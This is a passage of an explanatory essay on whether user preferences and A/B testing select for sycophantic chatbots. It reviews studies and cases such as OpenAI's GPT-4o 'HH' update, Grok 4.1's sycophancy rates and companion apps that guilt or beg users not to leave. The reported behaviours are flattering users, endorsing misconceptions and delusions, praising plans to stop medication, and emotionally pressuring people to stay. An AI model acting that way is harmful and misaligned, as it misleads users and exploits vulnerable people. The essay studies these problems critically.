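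They also collected 266 misconceptions and tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) used to train Claude 2. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore probably reflects a preference for answers that include an explanation.

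Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction as well, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their choices measure how well people spot a persuasive falsehood and are little evidence of how much people enjoy being agreed with.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) has since examined three collections of human choices. An AI grader scored the answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The last two columns below give the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

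| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 overall; +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. These are raw counts, so other qualities of the winning answers may explain some of the advantage.

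Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and often appropriate, since people reasonably like to hear that they are right when they are. That is true of the averages, but the Arena figure for invalid moral claims is worrying because it is the largest gap they list for the site and concerns cases where the user most needed correcting. Arena's overall gap also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, whereas the gap among Anthropic's crowdworkers fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

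Community Alignment asked people in five countries to compare four answers at a time, as part of a project on differences in values. Its raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers to invalid moral claims. The three collections differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so it is unclear which of these affects the preference for agreeable answers. Still, choosing between variants by Arena votes would probably give a developer a more agreeable model than using Community Alignment's raters would.

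### Advice about one's own behaviour

People may find agreement most tempting when they ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. (An earlier version, Cheng (2025), covered two of the three, with 1,604 people.)

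In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality | Likelihood of returning |
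| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. A developer who chose versions by rated quality or users' intention to return would favour the one that made people less willing to apologise, and neither measure would capture the harm to the other person.

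In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied tone separately from agreement, writing each reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on rated quality or on willingness to return, so people were responding to the endorsement.

However, the other chatbot in the comparison told people they were wrong, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

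A similar doubt applies to *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their views. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Raters asked to choose the fairer model may therefore choose the one that agrees with them.

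A later series of experiments included a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people each hold short conversations about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

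That leaves 45% who preferred one of the other two. If a company kept only the most popular of these three chatbots, all of its users would get the sycophantic one.

### When flattery backfires

Open flattery can lower people's trust in a model. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced position, and either complimented the user or stayed neutral in manner. Moving towards the user's opinion made a chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust if it also complimented the user, but had the opposite effects if it didn't.

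Sun and Wang suggest that people take one friendly signal as sincere but see several together as a strategy. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in their first experiment, where endorsement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm. But Sun and Wang tested only one topic and measured trust, so their result may not apply to votes.

If it does, repeated choice would tend to remove models that flatter users openly and keep those that agree without flattering. Less open flattery would be an improvement, but the remaining sycophancy could be harder to notice, because spotting undeserved agreement in a transcript requires knowing that the user was wrong, while compliments are easy to see.

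### Liking and wanting over several weeks

Most of these experiments lasted one conversation. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but over a longer period people can come to want something they enjoy less and less, as some gamblers do.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with chatbots. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. With it, they controlled how much Meta's Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with the user, through behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They made five versions, from strongly relationship-avoiding (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1), and assigned each of 2,028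 British adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. People never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

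If the gap shrank steadily, it was still between nine and ten points at the end of the first week, so a week-long test would have missed most of the decline. A vote after one conversation would have measured the appeal when it was strongest.

Wanting, by contrast, increased over the month. Kirk and colleagues measured it by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness averaged about six points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. It rose for everyone, slightly faster for those versions, but much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so the rise may not have been steady. After the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about six points.

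Across the trial, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder at the end of conversations. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The month of friendlier conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

The participants had agreed to talk every weekday, so the trial can't show who would have come back unprompted. Still, if a developer switched from votes to return visits to avoid rewarding short-lived appeal, they might end up rewarding attachment, which in the trial had not faded by the end of the month.

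Engagement and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about +0.5, and people liked the strongest version less. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at about +0.28. On these figures, repeated choice would have pushed that year's models towards more relationship-seeking, but not as far as the strongest version.

The appeal of agreement may last longer than the appeal of friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those assigned a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal decisions. The sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. In Kirk's trial, people in every condition felt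 less understood over time. The trials used different models and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot also ended up somewhat less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), an effect that ratings of the chatbot would not capture.

### What else changes when a model becomes warmer

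Training a model to sound warm may also make it more agreeable, though a warm tone need not come with agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations, making them warmer while keeping the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared the trained models with the original ones on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

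The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, so the warm models were also more sycophantic.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training had not made them less capable in general. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect.

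The training changed more than tone, though. The instructions to GPT-4o in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also included reassuring users and validating their feelings. A purely stylistic change might do less harm.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth was the cause. They reconstructed the experiment with about ten times as many conversations and added a version trained on the original, unaltered replies. That version often deteriorated at least as much as the warm one. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, accuracy on questions about common falsehoods fell by nine points whichever set of replies it was trained on.

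This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same conversations did so little damage in the earlier study. The results may differ partly because Shi and colleagues used much more training data, and at least two of their three models were smaller than any in the cold-training test. Ordinary training damage could then have hidden the effect of warmth. Their sycophancy test also left little room to detect an increase, because the untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time.

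Shi and colleagues also trained models to vary their tone by topic, such as being direct about mathematics and warm in emotional support. These models scored higher than uniformly warm models on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This held in all six comparisons, which covered three models and two sets of training data. On the larger set, the uniformly warm models scored higher for the quality of their counselling replies, so someone choosing between those variants on that basis would have picked the less honest one each time.

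### Why the traits go together, and what could separate them

In the breeders' terms, errors and sycophancy would then be correlated responses to selection for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link comes from human writing, in which people often avoid contradicting each other when they are being kind. A model that learns to write more like a supportive friend may also learn to avoid contradiction.

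The experiment shows that training can shift both traits together within one model, but it doesn't measure how closely they are correlated among the variants a developer compares. We would need that correlation to apply the breeder's equation.

If the link comes mainly from the examples a model learns from, different examples should weaken it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on replies that disagree warmly, such as those of skilled therapists. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is somewhat encouraging, because its training method made four models safer while leaving them warmer than the originals. The researchers suspected the method worked by separating the internal patterns for warmth and compliance. But the overlap between those patterns also shrank under the comparison training, so they call that explanation exploratory.

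Separating warmth from sycophancy would remove only the sycophancy that is a by-product of warmth. In Cheng's experiments, people preferred endorsement whatever the tone, so their choices would still favour a variant that agreed too readily.

Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but that the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme. A model that acknowledged the user's feelings and then gave both sides might therefore keep much of that appeal without making attitudes more extreme, though users would still have to choose it over one that simply agreed.

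## What have live A/B tests with users picked?

Most experiments on agreeable chatbots used paid participants. Live A/B tests instead show developers what ordinary users like and come back to. Companies rarely publish the results, so outsiders know about them mainly from a few announcements, one newspaper investigation and an early paper in which a company described its tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

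OpenAI's sycophantic update is the best-documented case. The company explained it in two posts, and in November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

OpenAI's posts describe a single updated model that combined several separately tested changes. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tried those on some users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the answers of one version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

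OpenAI had been tracking return visits for some time. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, told the newspaper that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, a decision that was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI's posts mention only "usage patterns".

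Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member told the newspaper that it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

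According to all the accounts, OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

HH reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints about unearned flattery began right away. When someone jokingly asked ChatGPT to assess a plan for a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

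The average user may well have preferred HH over a few days, and the complaints don't prove that the A/B test result was wrong. They came from the most vocal people, and anyone who enjoyed the flattery had less reason to post about it.

It is also unclear how much of the flattery came from choosing HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If every version on the shortlist had the same training signal, HH may have been no more sycophantic than the versions it beat. Calculating the selection term of the Price equation would require sycophancy scores for the losing versions, and neither OpenAI's posts nor the newspaper gives them.

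### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, and described its responses as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that GG had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. GG's sycophancy therefore survived because it was in the same weights as those improvements.

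HH would also have seemed to add less flattery when compared only with GG than when compared with a version from before the March update.

There had been signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The newspaper later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison between versions, we can't tell how many of these crises would have happened with a less agreeable model. But some of these people came back every day for hours, and daily use like theirs raises a model's return rate, which counts in its favour.

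### GPT-5 and the protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o without warning and replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit complaint with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o's warmth had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of GPT-5's release, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, though only paying users got it.

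The newer model's manner was still a commercial problem. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Business customers could use it in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

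Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that the 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That percentage probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because only paying users could choose it, they had to select it deliberately, and the newer models had become warmer by then.

The protests don't show what most users preferred either. In April 2025 the loudest users wanted less flattery, and in August the loudest wanted GPT-4o's warmth back. Some people may have wanted both, since warmth and flattery are different.

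### Long conversations or returning users

Different measures of user behaviour can favour different systems, as an early series of tests shows on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests. A model with six billion weights generated several possible replies to each message, usually four, and a small reward model picked the one to show.

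The researchers trained three reward models on past conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
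| --- | --- | --- |
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3% gain would raise a return rate of 10% to about 13%. A developer who selected for conversation length would have chosen the reward model that improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two is probably real, but the third's lead over the second could be chance.

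Short tests can miss benefits as well as harms. Retention gains grew during the month, so a test of a few days would have understated them.

Explicit ratings were less useful. Of the replies users rated, 84% got the top mark of four stars. A reward model targeting four stars had almost no effect on conversation length (+1.2%, well within the margin of error), while one targeting at least two stars increased it by 8.7%. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a variant could lose a live test just because it was slow.

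Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal for a chatbot meant to entertain, and did not measure whether users were better off. The live test compared ways of picking replies from the same underlying chatbot.

### Grok 4.1

A more recent case includes a measurement of sycophancy. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, quietly gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model won 64.78% of blind side-by-side comparisons with the previous production model, a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale. The announcement omits the number of comparisons and who judged them.

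xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, includes a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate was 7% for Grok 4. For Grok 4.1 it was 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it answered directly. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the rate went from 43% to 49% and 46%. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and less sycophantic and found that this helped, but the released model still scored worse than Grok 4 on both.

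Users may therefore have preferred a more sycophantic model, but the two tests may have used different baselines. The sycophancy test compares Grok 4.1 with Grok 4, while the live test compared it with xAI's production model at the time, which may not have been Grok 4. xAI had also trained Grok 4.1 for style and personality, using other AI models as judges, so the increase in sycophancy probably came from training rather than from users' choices in the live test. Users may also have preferred the new model for other reasons. xAI reports that it made fewer factual errors than an earlier fast model when both answered directly with web search, so a winning model can be both more accurate and more sycophantic than earlier models.

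The increase did not last. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 4% on the same test, or 3% when several copies of the model work together. In simulated conversations with users who held delusions, Grok 4 validated the delusion 4% of the time, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1 and 2% for Grok 4.20. The company credits improved training against sycophancy.

In another of the card's tests, xAI took real conversations and made two versions of each, in which the user held opposite beliefs. Grok 4 gave substantially different answers in 36% of pairs, and Grok 4.20 did so in 35%, or 38% with several copies. The training seems to have reduced sycophancy about simple facts and delusions without making answers less dependent on what the user believes. Some of that dependence may be harmless, since a good answer can take account of a user's views. The card gives no live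 preference result for Grok 4.20, so it is unclear whether users liked the less sycophantic model less.

### Chatbots that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, make money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers ran 200 short conversations per app, each ending with a farewell, and GPT-4o played the user for most of each conversation. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the farewell used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation, never did this.

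The audit can't show why the apps reply this way. Live tests may have favoured such replies, or the models may have learned them from fiction and role-play.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five replies like those in the audit, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

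| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
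| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than a neutral goodbye. An A/B test that counted minutes or messages would therefore have favoured all five, including the two that made people most inclined to quit. Some of the extra messages were protests. In the conversations the researchers examined, 75% of the participants who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave, and one wrote "You can't stop me".

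The promise of one more thing to say kept people longest, by arousing their curiosity, and did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. Measuring intention to quit would therefore have exposed the begging and the grabbing, but not this promise. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise did not make them expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than a neutral goodbye did.

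The participants had not used the chatbot before, and the quitting figures are based on what they said they intended to do with an app that doesn't exist. De Freitas and colleagues therefore don't show how regular users would behave over several months.

### Why short tests mislead

Search engines ran into the same problem years earlier. In an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor results, but searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads had become relatively more useful. If Microsoft had chosen versions by either measure, it would have kept the bug.

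They split the number of searches into three factors:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes without a search. The number of users can't show which version is better, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. The number of searches per session should usually fall when a search engine improves, because people find answers sooner, but it also falls if they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend selecting for sessions per user, assuming that satisfied users come back more often.

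Messages per conversation with a chatbot, like searches per session, can rise because people find the conversation worthwhile or because the first answer was bad. By this reasoning, OpenAI was right to look at how often people came back, but HH also did well on that measure.

Part of the problem may be that people need time to learn what a product is worth to them. Google ran into this with the ads on its search pages. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but users who see many poor ones learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that ads blindness depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked.

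Running an A/B test for longer is not enough to measure such learning. Seasons and other changes to the site also alter the results, often by more than the learning does. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a simple solution:

1. Show two groups the same page, to check that they behave alike.
2. Show one group the new version and the other the old one, usually for about three months.
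3. Show both groups the same page again, and compare them.

Everyone sees the same thing in the last step, so any difference must come from what people learned earlier. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the new version to a different set of users each day. These users had almost always seen the old version before, so the difference between them and the long-term group showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

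After these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test could have favoured showing more advertisements.

A chatbot developer could run the same kind of test by giving one group an agreeable variant and another a more candid one for three months, then giving everyone the same model. If the first group then returned more often than the second, or trusted wrong answers more readily, the agreeable variant must have changed their habits. Three months would be a long test for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, and Meta's live tests of its social chatbots typically lasted seven days. Google's researchers used their long studies to build models that predicted long-term effects from short-term measurements,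 and a chatbot developer might do the same.

### Do people come back because a chatbot is useful?

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with traits whose appeal wears off, but flattery may satisfy people for a long time. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot.

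OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's interest in return visits, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a returning user shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". For much of what people do with a chatbot, this is a good argument, because a programmer whose code keeps failing will try another product. Kohavi and colleagues relied on the same reasoning at Bing. Return visits also provide evidence about answers that only the user can judge.

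The argument is weaker for personal advice, because users may never find out that the advice was bad. Heavy use also doesn't always go with doing well. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. People who are already lonely may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it harmed them.

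An average return rate doesn't show why people came back. Suppose 100,000 people try each of two variants, and on a given day 41% return to the first and 40% to the second. The first variant then has 1,000 more returning users. The test result would be the same whether those extra users came back to finish a spreadsheet or to be told again that they weren't to blame for a quarrel.

To tell the two apart, a developer would need to know what the additional visits were for. If they came mostly from people writing code or doing calculations, and those tasks succeeded more often, the variant was probably more useful. For personal advice, experts could grade a sample of conversations without knowing which variant wrote the replies, and the developer could ask users a month later how their decisions had turned out. Users' own reports would not be enough, because people who received sycophantic advice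 in Cheng's experiments rated it more highly.

The developer would also need to see how the extra use was spread across users. A small gain across many people suggests a slightly better product, while a large gain among a few people who talk for hours at night may indicate dependence. Asking people how they felt about losing access would help less, because they can miss a useful tool as well as a companion.

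If people return to a variant more often, but their tasks don't succeed more often and experts don't rate its advice higher, they are probably returning for some reason other than usefulness. That may be acceptable for an entertainment chatbot, as long as people later say they are glad they spent the time.

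## Do the winner's traits carry over into the next version?

A trait that brings users back to a variant shapes later models only if engineers pass it on. When OpenAI restored GG, its remaining sycophancy returned too, because restoring old weights reproduces every trait exactly. Building a new version copies traits less exactly, and the transmission term in the Price equation measures what this copying adds or loses.

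*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes four forces that can keep behaviour the same from one model to the next. One acts directly, when a model passes its behaviour to a later one without anyone deciding that it should, through training examples it wrote or text about it on the web. The other three work through people: the company finds changes burdensome, users and outside developers get used to how a model behaves, and the public comes to expect certain standards. Continuing training from the old model's weights is even more direct. Reused preference data falls between the direct route and the human ones, since it records people's choices among old models' answers.

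### Continuing from the same weights

Developers of open models publish checkpoints from different stages of training, so outsiders can see what each stage inherits from the last. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. The researchers showed each checkpoint 240 short accounts of things people had done, supplied a verdict ("wrong" or "acceptable") as if the model had given it, and then added an objection from a user. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after the objection than after a neutral remark.

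In most lines, models already gave in before post-training, and the later stages raised or lowered how much they did so overall. But post-training determined which accounts a model gave in on. For Tülu-3 8B, an open model, using its own checkpoint from preference training to predict the released model's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a sibling with the same base model (the model before post-training) but different post-training removed only 19%. So a developer who builds on the winner's finished weights will probably get a model that gives in on the same questions, while one who returns to the base model may get a similar amount of sycophancy on different questions.

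Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly disagree with Huang and Cai in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 13 checkpoints from five lines, they found that base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained model did. The results may differ partly because Huang and Cai supplied the first answer themselves. Both studies follow training stages within one release, so they show which traits a developer could inherit, but not which traits companies do inherit between releases.

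### Learning from the old model's text

A new version can also pick up traits from text the old version wrote, even if those traits don't appear in the text. In experiments on subliminal learning, a teacher model that prefers a particular animal writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers often comes to prefer the same animal.

A teacher model passes its preferences to a student much more effectively when the two are closely related. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had started from different random weights and seen their data in a different order, 19% of students did so, by a median of 0.8 points.

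Larger chat models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a Qwen model that preferred cats named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama model trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Preferences may transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose, which can reflect more of a model's style than numbers can.

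### What repeated copying does to a trait

A trait can pass from model to model without getting stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait gets stronger when each model learns from the one before. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They first gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), mystical effusiveness ("bliss"), contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment, which they taught through reckless financial advice.

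Starting with the seeded model, each model wrote training examples for the next. An AI grader scored the trait from 1 to 100 in each model's answers to 12 prompts. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the seeded model.

The experiments used three training methods. In the first, each model imitated its predecessor's chat answers. In the second, it imitated free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for model-written text on the web. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred answers came from the previous model and the rejected ones from the initial model.

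| Method | Each cycle starts from | What happened to the trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat answers | Initial model | Mostly held steady or faded; grew in a few settings |
| Documents | Initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents | Previous model | No significant growth |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly no growth |
| DPO | Previous model | Strong growth for bliss and lucky, moderate for contempt, very slight for misalignment |

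With enough examples, bliss stayed about level for at least 20 cycles. When a trait did grow under imitation, small changes could stop the growth. One model became luckier when seeded with 24 examples, but lost nearly all of the trait by the sixth cycle when seeded with 26.

Roe and colleagues also repeated some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the original seeded model, and in one of 170 that retrained it. The second figure may make growth look more fragile than it is, because some retrained models never acquired much of the trait.

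The models usually became less coherent as a trait grew stronger. One ended up writing little except strings of emoji, and no developer would release a model like that. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because models with amplified sycophancy stayed fluent while praising people for plans such as stopping their medication.

Reliable growth seems to require a preference that keeps pushing in one direction and models that each build on the last. In every DPO cycle, training pushed the model towards its latest answers and away from the initial model's, as if users always preferred the newer version. Restarting from the initial model mostly stopped the growth, and so did imitating documents without any preference, even when the weights carried over.

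Copying alone therefore rarely amplifies a trait. If a trait grows stronger with each release, repeated selection or renewed pressure in training is more likely to be the cause. These experiments were small, though, and the DPO runs covered only four traits, which did not include sycophancy.

Fading also limits what selection can do. Suppose a trait stands x above its starting level, each round of choosing adds s, and the next version keeps a fraction k of the total. Then:

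next level = k(x + s)

The trait levels off at ks ÷ (1 − k). In the earlier invented example, choosing added 0.33 standard deviations of sycophancy per round. If each new version kept half of the total increase, sycophancy would never rise more than 0.33 above where it began. If each kept 90%, sycophancy would be about 1.2 higher after five rounds and would level off near 3. So weak selection can produce a large change, but only if most of the increase survives each rebuild.

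### When people choose which outputs to copy

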